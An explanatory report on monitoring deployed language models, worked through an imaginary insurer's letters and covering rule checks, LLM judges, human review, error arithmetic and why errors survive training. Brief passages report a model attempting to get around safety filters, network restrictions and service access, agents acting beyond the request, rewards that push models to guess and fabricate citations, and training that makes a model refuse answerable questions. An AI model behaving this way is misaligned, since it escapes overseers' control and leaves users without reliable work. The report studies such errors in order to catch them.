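# Application-layer monitoring of AI systems: catching the errors that training, calibration and self-correction leave behind

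## What application-layer monitoring is and how its effect is counted

Application-layer monitoring is the set of checks an organisation builds around an AI model to catch the mistakes it still makes in use. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to produce text. Organisations use these models to draft letters, summarise records and operate other software. Developers reduce mistakes within the model itself by choosing a training objective (the score that training pushes the model to improve), improving its calibration (the match between how confident it is and how often it is right), and training it to correct its own mistakes. A wrong output or action that remains despite these model-internal controls is called a residual error.

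The application layer is the software, rules and people between a model's output and its use. Most organisations have far more control over this layer than over the model. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams running AI agents, systems in which a model works through a task in several steps and uses other software. Fourteen of the teams used off-the-shelf models without further training. The teams got their reliability mostly from the design around the model. They limited what the agent could access, kept its runs short and required a person's approval at critical steps.

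*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found that the field was only beginning to develop common terminology. It defines monitoring broadly, as any measurement of an AI system that is in at least partial operation, and sorts it into six categories that range from security to effects on society. Ordinary wrong outputs belong mostly to functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system continues to work as intended. The report argues that testing before launch cannot replace this monitoring, because the tests take place in controlled settings that leave out much of real use. The same input can also produce different outputs, so a model may later fail a test case it once passed.

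### One letter and four kinds of check

An imaginary insurer's model drafts 10,000 letters a day to customers, and 2% of them, or 200, are wrong. Real insurers work in much the same way. At Allstate, a large American insurer, generative AI helps word the 50,000 messages sent to customers each day, according to Kell (2025) in *How Allstate’s CIO is leaning on gen AI*. InvestmentNews' *Our insurance AI is nicer than our agents, Allstate says* puts the number of representatives who handle them at 23,000, or about two messages per person per day. Claims agents no longer write most of these messages but still check them for accuracy, as Tangermann reported in *Allstate Says Almost All Its Communications About Insurance Claims*. The practice is newer in Europe. When EIOPA (2026), the European Union's insurance supervisor, surveyed 347 insurers, nearly two-thirds were already using generative AI,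 most of them still at the proof-of-concept stage. They reported email drafting among their uses and cited inaccurate output most often as a risk.

Suppose the model drafts a letter to a customer whose kitchen has flooded. The letter offers her the right amount, $4,200, but gives her 60 days to appeal when her policy allows only 30. This makes it one of the day's 200 wrong letters.

Rule-based checks usually come first, because they cost almost nothing to run. A programmer writes a condition, and ordinary software tests it the same way every time. For example, rules can check that the claim number exists, that the amount in the letter equals the amount in the claim file, and that the letter contains a paragraph the law requires. The flood letter passes all three checks. A rule comparing the appeal period with the policy would have caught the error, but nobody thought to write one.

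The draft then goes to an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess a model's output. The insurer gives the judge the letter, the claim file and the policy, and instructs it to list every statement in the letter that the file or the policy does not support. This check can find mistakes that no programmer foresaw, but it can also miss the 60 days or object to a correct sentence.

Human review is the last check before the letter goes out. A claims handler may read every draft, as at Allstate, or only some. In the deployments that Pan and colleagues examined, teams that used LLM judges always paired them with people. The judge scored its confidence in each response, experts handled the low-scoring ones, and the team also reviewed a random sample of the high-scoring ones. An approval step is useful only if the system cannot bypass it. *Guarded Commits* (2026) describes a design for software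 that enforces the step. Before any irreversible action, the software checks that the approval is still valid and applies to the exact item being sent, so that a handler's approval of one draft cannot release another. Its creators have not yet compared its performance in deployment.

Suppose the handler, with 60 other drafts waiting, approves the flood letter and the insurer sends it. The remaining safeguard is workflow monitoring, which tracks the whole chain of work instead of one letter: which documents the system retrieved, what steps it took, how often each check raised a flag and what customers did next. Most of this happens after release, but some can happen before, for example when a log shows that the system has fetched last year's policy wording. *MATRI*, a health assistant for mothers, had a weekly routine of this sort (*MATRI*, 2026). Reviewers filtered the assistant's real conversations,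 removed duplicates and looked for missed emergencies, needless escalations, calculation errors and failures to find the right document. They did this to find and fix recurring faults, and did not try to estimate an overall error rate.

The first three kinds of check normally act before release, and workflow monitoring acts mainly after it. But an insurer can also run its rules or its LLM judge over letters it sent last month, which is too late for those letters but may reveal a fault in time to correct the next ones. Waiting for errors to cause visible harm is slower still. One team in the study by Pan and colleagues, whose agent prepared requests for insurance approval, learned of mistakes only through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals.

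When no employee reviews a model's output before it reaches the customer, every check before release has to be automatic. Travelers, another American insurer, has a voice assistant that takes car damage claims without a person on the line. OpenAI (2026), which supplies the models, reported that 85–90% of customers who use the assistant complete their filing that way. This arrangement is not yet the norm. Of the 31 practitioners who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluated their deployed agents, 74% relied on people, 52% on language models and 42% on rules. Respondents could choose several methods, and the percentages are rough because the sample is small.

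Safety engineers have long stacked imperfect checks, a practice called defence in depth. Nuclear engineers began with physical barriers between radioactive material and the public, then added successive levels of equipment and procedure to protect the barriers themselves. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels, from preventing faults in normal operation to emergency response outside the plant. Each level comes into play when the one before it fails, and the report treats their independence as a key element. The best-known picture of the idea is the psychologist James Reason's Swiss cheese model. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, an article for doctors, likened each defence to a slice of cheese whose holes keep opening, shutting and moving, so that harm usually follows only when the holes in many slices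 momentarily line up. Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, trace the picture to 1987, when the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched overlapping planes and Reason added holes. Rob Lee later suggested the comparison with cheese. Critics have called the model too simple an account of accidents, but it is still used, and the International AI Safety Report (2025) applies it to the safeguards around AI.

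### Counting what gets through

The Swiss cheese picture doesn't give an insurer the numbers it needs to decide whether its checks are worth having. In this example, a single automated check sends whatever it flags to a claims handler. The check examines 100 of the 200 wrong letters and flags 80. The handler corrects 72 of those and lets the other 8 through. The remaining columns of the insurer's day follow from these figures and an assumption that the check also flags 2% of the correct letters.

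| Quantity | Meaning | The insurer's day |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of wrong outputs that a check examines at all | 100 of 200, or 50% |
| Detection rate | Share of the wrong outputs examined that the check flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Coverage | Reach times detection rate: the share of all wrong outputs that monitoring flags | 80 of 200, or 40% |
| Stop rate | Share of flagged errors that someone or something blocks or corrects before they do harm | 72 of 80, or 90% |
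| Escape rate | Share of all outputs that are wrong and get through every check | 128 of 10,000, or 1.28% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of correct outputs that a check flags by mistake | 196 of 9,800, or 2% |
| Yield | Share of outputs released automatically, neither withheld nor sent to a person | 9,724 of 10,000, or 97.24% |

The escape rate follows from the others. Let p be the model's error rate, the share of its outputs that are wrong before any check. Monitoring flags a share of those errors equal to the coverage, and the stop rate is the share of flagged errors that go no further, so coverage times stop rate is the share of all errors that monitoring stops. The rest escape:

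escape rate = p × (1 − coverage × stop rate)

For the insurer, this is 0.02 × (1 − 0.40 × 0.90) = 0.02 × 0.64 = 0.0128. The check finds 80% of the errors that reach it, but lowers the overall error rate by only 36%, from 2% to 1.28%.

Of the 128 wrong letters that escaped, the check never examined 100, it examined and passed 20, and the handler approved 8 that it had flagged. A perfect detection rate would still leave 110 wrong letters a day, and a perfect stop rate would leave 120. Extending the same check to every letter, without improving it, would leave 56. The share of errors stopped is the product of reach, detection rate and stop rate, so it cannot exceed the lowest of the three, which for this insurer is reach. A buyer can therefore learn little from a supplier's advertised detection rate without knowing what share of the errors the check will examine.

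Reach is the share of all errors that occur in the examined letters. It equals the share of letters examined only when errors are as common among those letters as among the rest. If the insurer checks the half of its letters that mention money, and 70% of its errors occur in those letters, its reach is 70%. If most of its errors are instead wrong dates in letters that mention no money, its reach may be far below 50%.

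The stop rate includes errors corrected before they cause harm, even if the letter has already been sent. If a weekly review finds the error in the flood letter on the tenth day and the insurer writes again with the right deadline, the customer still has 20 days to appeal, so the error counts as stopped. If the letter had led her to sign away a claim on the second day, the same review would have come too late. A check after release can lower the escape rate only for errors that take a while to cause harm. For other errors, it is useful for reducing p for future letters.

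False alarms do not appear in the formula, but somebody has to deal with them. The handler in the example receives 276 flagged letters a day, of which 80 are wrong and 196 are fine. Flagging more freely would raise the detection rate and lower the yield, and the handler would spend more of the day reading correct letters. (Some papers on automated decisions call the yield "coverage", which invites confusion with the share of errors flagged.)

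*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) proves when a check can avoid both escapes and false alarms. For a model that can produce any finite string of text, a computable check can block every forbidden output and pass every permissible one if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always determine whether an output violates it. An insurer's rule that "the amount in the letter must equal the amount in the claim file" is decidable, so software can enforce it exactly. If a policy is undecidable, a computable check that blocks every forbidden output must also block infinitely many permissible ones. The proof does not show how often a given check errs in practice.

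The escape-rate formula gives a misspelt street name and a wrongly refused claim the same weight, and it is accurate only if the handler's corrections introduce no new mistakes. When there are several checks, the coverage in the formula must be their combined coverage, which can be worked out by multiplying their separate miss rates only if the checks fail independently. The insurer also can't observe all the inputs directly. It can count the letters its check flagged, and the handler can say which of those were wrong, but the 9,724 letters that went out automatically include 120 wrong ones that were not flagged and look like the rest. To learn that these exist, the insurer has to draw an audit sample, a set of letters picked at random and examined closely.

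## Why errors survive training objectives, calibration and self-correction

In the insurer example, 2% of letters are wrong before any checks, despite whatever the model's developer did to prevent mistakes. Training, calibration and self-correction each remove some errors, but their limits explain why the rest survive.

### Training objectives and the incentive to guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. In post-training, developers use further examples and rewards to make it follow instructions and answer questions well. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining produces confident false statements, usually called hallucinations, and that the way developers grade models afterwards causes them to persist.

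The pretraining half of the argument holds even if every sentence in the training text is true. A model can learn spelling and grammar because they follow patterns, and it can then get new cases right. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, but a model that has never seen the date still learns that sentences about birthdays contain dates, so it produces one. The proof uses the model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate when generating text is then at least about twice the rate at which this classifier misclassifies statements. When nothing in the training text separates the true birthday from the other 364 dates, the classifier often misjudges statements about it, so the model must often generate false ones.

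For arbitrary facts of this sort, the error rate of a pretrained model should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of items seen only once in a sample to estimate how likely the next item is to be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) had already reached a similar result for a simpler setting. Neither proof means that errors are inevitable in a finished product. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a program that looked up a fixed set of questions in a database and answered "I don't know" to everything else would not hallucinate, though it would be of little use for most questions.

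Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but most tests give it no credit for doing so. A model with a 30% chance of being right on each of ten questions can expect three points if it guesses every time, and none if it admits that it doesn't know. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. Developers choose between versions of a model partly by such scores, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

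The proposed remedy is one that some school exams have long used, which is to take points away for wrong answers. Let a correct answer earn 1 point and "I don't know" earn 0, and let a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, where t is a threshold stated in the question. A model whose chance of being right is c can then expect this score from answering:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t) = (c − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when c is greater than t, so the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, and 9 points at 90%. With a penalty of 1, the model that guessed on all ten questions can expect 3 − 7 = −4 points and would do better to abstain. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading is the case t = 0, where any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

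In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show the effect in two OpenAI models' scores on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly all of them and got more than three-quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that a language model doesn't choose to guess, because it only ever generates text and so cannot withhold an answer, whatever the reward. That seems too strong. "I don't know" is also text, and the models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often when the question stated a higher confidence threshold.

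It is harder to show that rewards caused the guessing. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research to twelve versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. The rate of made-up citations was 4.8% in the versions that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in the post-trained ones. Asking for sources raised the rate sharply in the post-trained versions but not in the pretrained ones. However, the rise was not largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, as Naboulsi predicted before the experiment that it would be. A model might also supply citations on request simply because it has learned to follow instructions. Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not run.

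Some developers have tried using the penalty as a training reward as well as a test score, which can backfire. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can learn to refuse everything. If answering every question loses points on average, training makes the model less willing to answer, even when it would be right. Once it refuses nearly everything, it produces too few answers for training to reward, and the mechanism that should hold it near its original behaviour also weakens. The average reward climbs towards zero throughout, so the training run appears to be going well. In the paper's test, a small model took only ten training steps to stop answering questions it could still solve.

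*KARL* (2026) describes a similar "abstention trap" in another fairly small model, but the trap is avoidable. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models.

Even when it works, a fixed penalty trains the model for a single confidence threshold, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) notes. An insurer may want a much higher threshold for a letter refusing a claim than for one confirming an address. The paper proposes training models to respond to whatever threshold the user states. Che and colleagues propose that the model answer every question and report its confidence, so that the organisation deploying it can set the threshold.

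### Calibration

A model's reported confidence is useful for setting thresholds only if it is accurate. A model is perfectly calibrated if 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, and the same holds at every other confidence level.

If a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 answers, each with 95% confidence, about 50 of them will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.95 × 0.05), or about 7, so the number of wrong answers will usually be between 36 and 64. Confidence doesn't distinguish the wrong answers from the right ones, because it is the same for all 1,000. A threshold of 90% releases all the errors, and a threshold of 96% withholds every answer, including the 950 or so that are right.

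Confidence can help find errors if it varies between answers. Suppose the model instead gives 500 answers at 99% and 500 at 91%. It is still perfectly calibrated and makes about 50 errors, but about 45 of them are now in the second group. Someone who reviews only that group will read half of the answers and see about 90% of the errors, but will miss about five in the 99% group. An organisation therefore needs to know both whether a model is calibrated and how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The insurer's model could be perfectly calibrated while giving every letter a confidence of 98%, and the flood letter with the wrong appeal period would then have the same score as the other 9,999.

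Real models are not perfectly calibrated, and post-training can make their calibration worse. OpenAI's 2023 measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, reproduced by Kalai and colleagues, show that the model was well calibrated after pretraining but less well calibrated after reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that uses rewards. Overconfidence persisted in newer models. In the SimpleQA experiment, Kalai and colleagues told four leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so each would have scored higher by refusing every question.

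A model may also sound surer than it is. Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its Claude model Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. A customer or claims handler reading such an answer has no warning that it needs checking.

### Self-correction

In 2023 researchers found that asking a model to check its own work often failed to catch what training and calibration had missed. Without outside feedback, models struggled to correct their reasoning, and their answers often got worse when they tried. In other experiments, models could repair a mistake if someone told them which step was wrong, but could not reliably find the step themselves.

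Theron (2026) separated these two abilities in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*. Four openly available models solved mathematics problems step by step and stated their confidence after each step. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, then used the reference solutions to find the first wrong step in each failed attempt. Theron checked a sample of 30 attempts by hand and agreed exactly with Claude Opus 5.5 on 28.

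The models gave almost no sign of noticing their errors. Their average confidence in the first wrong step ranged from 95.3% to 99.9%. Confidence in the solution up to that point fell by 10 points or more at fewer than 2% of the errors in three of the models, and at fewer than 9% in the fourth. Stated confidence was little better than chance at distinguishing sound steps from faulty ones at the same point in a solution.

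Theron then replaced the stated confidence at the wrong step with 10% and let the model continue. Compared with a stated confidence of 95%, this raised the share of attempts that recovered by between 3.7 and 22.5 percentage points, depending on the model. The models could therefore make repairs when an outside signal cast doubt on their work. But when Theron lowered the stated confidence after correct steps, the share of problems solved fell by as much as 22.8 points. An application that sends flagged drafts back to the model for revision runs the same risk, because each false alarm could lead the model to spoil a correct draft.

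Better training can improve a model's ability to check. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had small models solve mathematics problems and then judge whether their own solutions were right. A program compared each solution with the known answer and rewarded the model for a correct judgement. Other copies of the models received rewards for solving the problems instead. The researchers then tested how well each version judged solutions written by a different model:

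| Model size | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training models to check solutions helped at every size, and these models solved problems about as well as those trained to solve them. However, this training improved the largest model's checking hardly more than ordinary training did, and the model still misjudged about three solutions in ten. It may do worse on its own solutions, since models tend to accept their own wrong answers more readily than others'. The method also needs known answers, which are easy to get in mathematics but not for an insurer's letters.

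Information about an error can also be present inside a model but missing from its output. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) gave a small model three-digit additions and trained simple classifiers on its internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. On a test where half the model's answers were wrong, the best classifier predicted with more than 90% accuracy whether an answer would be right. The researchers also used classifiers to decide which steps the model should redo in word problems that needed only addition. This corrected up to 11% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. An insurer that uses a model through a supplier's online service normally cannot see these activations, so it can't build such a classifier itself.

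All three experiments used small models and mathematics. Leading developers now train much larger models to reason at length and backtrack when something looks wrong, which removes some kinds of error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, returned two or three, while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, reliably counts such letters. Extra reasoning works here because the question contains everything needed for the answer. It can't supply a birthday the model never learned or a policy clause the model was never given.

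### How often leading models are wrong

Kalai and colleagues tested models from four developers on the same SimpleQA questions. A typical question is in which years a certain Mexican politician was vice president. The researchers also tried a simple form of self-checking, in which each model answered twice and withheld its answer if it judged that the two disagreed. Each percentage below is the share of wrong answers, calculated by subtracting the paper's score with a penalty for errors from its score without one.

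| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right after self-check | Wrong after self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

The self-check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also removed some right answers from every model. In the remaining errors, the model had either failed to notice that its two answers differed or given two wrong answers that agreed, so comparing them could not reveal the mistake.

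These were the leading models of late 2025. Developers have since released stronger ones, but the trade-off between answering and abstaining remains. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions it must answer without looking anything up. It gives more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score is slightly lower. A buyer who compared only their correct answers would therefore prefer the model that makes more errors.

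Developers' figures also depend on how they run their tests. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its announcement gave the model's best score at any effort level, meaning how much computation it spends on a problem. An organisation that runs the model at a lower effort level may see more errors than the published scores suggest. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy also found that the model's technical report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), did not always properly explain how OpenAI had carried out the evaluations. In that report, OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

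The insurer can't use any of these figures as its p, because SimpleQA tests recall of obscure facts, while the insurer's model writes from a claim file and a policy. That model could get amounts and names right far more often than the table suggests and still make mistakes that no factual quiz would measure.

### The kinds of error left over

Developers measure confident factual errors more than any other kind. In these errors, the model states a wrong date, amount or legal rule in the same tone as a right one. Access to documents reduces them but does not eliminate them. Naboulsi cites 2025 research that found error rates of 17% to 33% in commercial legal research tools, which search a case database before answering.

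An omission is harder to notice because every sentence in the output may be true. If the insurer's model leaves out the customer's right to appeal, a fact-checker has no false claim to find, and the model's high confidence in each statement can be justified. Checking for omissions requires a separate list of what the letter should contain, such as required paragraphs or the facts in the claim file that affect the customer's decision.

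Misread instructions can likewise produce text that is accurate but wrong for its purpose. Suppose a claims handler asks for a letter offering a first payment while the insurer assesses the rest of the damage, and the model writes a letter offering a final settlement. The amount and claim number are right. If the model reviews its draft using the same misreading, it will judge that the letter meets the request.

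The application sometimes gives the model the wrong context. It may retrieve last year's policy, attach another customer's file or cut off a long document before the relevant clause. The model can then read its input perfectly and still write a wrong response. Better training or calibration won't reliably fix this, and self-correction only checks the draft against the same faulty context. The organisation has to look for these faults in the application layer, because that is where they occur.

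Agents can also take actions that nobody asked for. A model asked by the insurer to draft a letter might also close the claim, because that looks like the next step. In its internal monitoring of Opus 5, Anthropic found occasional attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions, and rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately. In these cases the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. Such attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored.

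That rate is low, but an agent may produce many outputs during one task. If a task takes 100 outputs and each has an independent 0.01% chance of such an attempt, about 1% of tasks will include one. The figure also covers only attempts to get past a restriction, so it excludes errors such as closing the wrong claim when the agent has permission to close claims.

The same visible mistake can be a different one of these kinds depending on its cause. The flood letter gave the customer 60 days to appeal instead of 30. If the model had the current policy and still wrote 60, it made a factual error, and a check that compares the letter with the policy could catch it. If the application had retrieved an old policy that allowed 60 days, the same check would use that policy and pass the letter.

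## Rule-based checks on outputs

A rule-based check is ordinary code, so it can only compare an output with something a person has supplied, such as a pattern, a limit, a record or a formal statement of what should be true. The checks below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest, by how much a pass rules out.

Suppose a storm tears tiles off a customer's roof, and the insurer's model drafts a letter about the claim. The letter has four faults:

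- Its date is "2026-13-04".
- It lists $3,100 for the roof and $1,450 for a ceiling, subtracts a $500 deductible and offers a total of $4,150.
- It asks for receipts under clause 14.7, but the policy ends at clause 12.
- It refuses to pay for a soaked carpet under clause 6.3, which excludes damage from groundwater. The claim file shows that the water was rain coming through the roof.

### Format, range and business rules

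Format and type validation checks whether part of the output matches the expected pattern or data type. Developers often have the model return labelled fields, such as the date, the items and the total, because code can read a field more reliably than a paragraph. The storm letter fails this check because there is no thirteenth month. If the model had written 4 November instead of 4 December, the date would have passed.

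Aalto University's *Validation, Errors, and Fallbacks*, a lesson for programmers, recommends validating whatever parts of the output later code depends on. In its example, a program needs a summary and a list of risks, so the code checks that the summary is text and the risks are a list. An empty summary and an empty list would pass these checks. The lesson also advises deciding in advance what the program should do after a failure. If the connection drops, the program can try again, but if an answer is well-formed and of poor quality, the program may need to ask the user a question.

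Range and business rules compare a value with limits that the organisation sets. For example, a payment must be above zero and no higher than the policy's limit. Similar rules can cap what an agent may spend. The storm letter's $4,150 passes, as would any other wrong amount within the limits. The flood letter's 60 days would likewise have passed a rule that every appeal period must be between 14 and 90 days.

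In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, Maiorano (2026) measured what such structural rules catch and miss in a marketing assistant built from eight cooperating agents. Before each release, the quality gate ran a bank of questions through the new version, and code checked, among other things, whether each question was routed correctly, whether answers that needed a source cited one, and whether responses were fast enough. The gate rejected two of 38 test runs because only half of the answers that needed a source cited one, a fault that conventional software tests would have missed in both runs.

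Maiorano then gave an LLM judge 60 individual answers, 40 that the gate had accepted and 20 that it had rejected, without the gate's verdicts. The judge rejected 9 of the 40 accepted answers. Some ended early or were in the wrong language, some described nonexistent product features, and others gave a generic reply to a specific question. The judge also accepted 13 of the 20 answers that the gate had rejected. The gate had rejected nine of those for taking too long and four for failures in routing or extracting measurements, none of which shows in the text of an answer.

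The 9 rejections are weak evidence of how often such a gate errs. Even if the 40 answers were a simple random sample, the true share could be from about 12% to 38%. The judge may also have been wrong. Two people who rated the same 60 answers agreed on 83.3% of them, but both accepted most answers, so they would have agreed on about 74% by chance. Their kappa, a measure on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, was only 0.359. The study also covered a single system, and the judge came from the same family of models as the assistant. The study does show convincingly that the two checks test for different things.

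### Arithmetic reconciliation

Reconciliation repeats a calculation using the numbers in an output and compares the results. The items in the storm letter come to $4,050, so the code rejects the total of $4,150. But it would accept a letter that left out a $600 item and added up the rest correctly. Comparing each item with the claim file would catch that omission, provided the file is complete. The insurer could also prevent errors in the total by having code calculate it.

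Rule-based checks can also run while a model is still reasoning. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026), a program scans a model's working for equations as the model writes them. It calculates both sides of each equation, substituting sample numbers for any variables. If the sides differ, it interrupts the model, deletes anything written after the faulty line and adds a short note giving the two values that should have matched, but not the right answer. The model then continues from the note, with at most three interruptions per question.

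The researchers gave 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems to three openly available models, five times each with the checker and five times without:

| Model | Right without checker | Right with checker | Reduction in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 1.8% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 14.9% |

Each check took 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and needed no extra model call. The models wrote 6–7% more text, mostly because they reworked the faulty steps. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points on answers where the checker found a fault and hardly changed on the rest, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the improvement.

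Depending on the model, the checker found a faulty equation in 22–72% of the answers that were wrong without it, and 21–51% of those answers became correct once it intervened. It checks each equation in isolation, so it cannot detect that the model misread the question, chose a poor strategy or calculated correctly from a false premise. It can also flag an equation that holds only under the problem's assumptions.

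The checker flagged many answers that would have been right anyway. It found a fault in more than half of the largest model's answers, although only 37.6% were wrong without the checker. In some of these cases, the model may have made a real mistake and later corrected it. Theron's experiments showed that questioning correct steps can spoil a solution, but here the flagged answers improved on balance. All three models are small by current standards, and the gain for a leading model could be quite different.

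### Lookup in a trusted record

In a lookup, code takes an identifier from the output, such as a clause number, a price or the name of a court case, and searches for it in a record the organisation trusts. The storm letter fails because it cites clause 14.7, which isn't in the insurer's copy of the policy. Clause 6.3 exists, so it passes. It would still pass if the code also compared the letter's quotation of the clause with the policy word for word, because the model quoted it accurately but applied it to the wrong kind of water.

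Made-up citations also appear in court filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, identified more than 1,000 filings that contained them. They also gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight generations of ChatGPT models and looked up the cases cited. 6.57% of the citations in GPT-5.1's documents referred to a case that did not exist or had a different name, compared with 1.23% for the best GPT-4o models of mid-2024. These figures leave out real cases cited for claims they do not support. As *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) points out, a database lookup often exposes an invented case, but finding a misrepresented one requires checking the claim against the case.

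Checking legal citations takes more than a lookup. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave GPT-5 search tools to find them. GPT-5 reliably caught nonexistent cases and wrong case names, but only 52.8% of wrong page numbers. Overall it caught 84.4% of the errors, and its published scores imply that roughly three in five of its flags were false alarms.

Even a plain lookup can be uncertain when the same item goes by slightly different names. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a program that compares each reference a model generates with two databases of scholarly papers and scores the closest match. It labels a reference as existing if the score is at least 0.85, fabricated if it is below 0.60, and unresolved in between. When the researchers checked 100 references by hand, they confirmed 97% of the "existing" labels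 and 88% of the "fabricated" ones. The unresolved group contained both real papers with incomplete records and fabricated references that resembled real ones, so a person would have to sort them.

A lookup also depends on how complete the record is. Naboulsi checked 40,840 citations against five databases and could not determine whether 35.4% of them were real. Academic databases do not cover American case law, for instance, so a court case missing from them may still be real. Gaps in the record therefore cause false alarms but do not let fabricated citations through. Outdated entries are more dangerous because they can let errors through, as an old policy would with the flood letter.

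### Consistency under rewording

An organisation may have no record of the right answer but know that two inputs should give the same result. It can reword a request, run the model on both versions and use code to compare the fields that matter. For the storm claim, the insurer might reorder the adjuster's notes and compare the amount, the deadline and the clauses in the two drafts. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Maiorano notes that an earlier framework, CheckList, applied a similar idea to language models by making small changes to their inputs.

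The check is good at exposing results that depend on chance differences in phrasing. If one draft approves payment for the carpet and the other denies it, at least one is wrong, though the code cannot determine which. The check requires an extra run of the model and misses any error that the model repeats. If the model mistakes rain for groundwater both times, the two drafts agree and the storm letter passes. Free text is also hard to compare in code, since two correct letters may use quite different words.

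### Software tests

When the output is a program, the organisation can run it. For example, the insurer might ask a model to write the software that calculates payments. The insurer can then test the program by giving it a claim whose correct payment is known and checking the result. With 500 settled claims, the insurer has 500 tests, and passing them all shows that the program can handle the department's ordinary work.

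It may still fail on the first claim that involves two deductibles, if none of the 500 did. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verified but Vacuous* that passing a set of tests means only that no tested input triggered a bug. Programmers therefore test more inputs with fuzzing, in which a tool generates huge numbers of inputs and checks for crashes. Fuzzing needs no list of correct answers, because a crash is wrong whatever the answer should have been. But without those answers, it cannot detect a program that pays the wrong amount without crashing.

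### Machine-checked proof

A proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input. Someone first writes the specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. A person or a model then writes the proof, and a proof checker verifies each step. The proof's author does not have to be reliable, because the checker rejects faulty proofs. This suits language models, which can make many attempts and keep one that passes.

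Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration of this so far. Anthropic and its partner Theorem used Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take experts years. This project took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The team started from existing fuzz tests and restated what each one checks for as a property to prove. The proofs cover 239 entry points, where a fuzzing tool feeds data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will finish normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check.

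No amount of testing could establish that, because the number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, and even a long-running fuzzing tool tries almost none of them. In the process, Claude found and patched bugs that had gone undetected for years.

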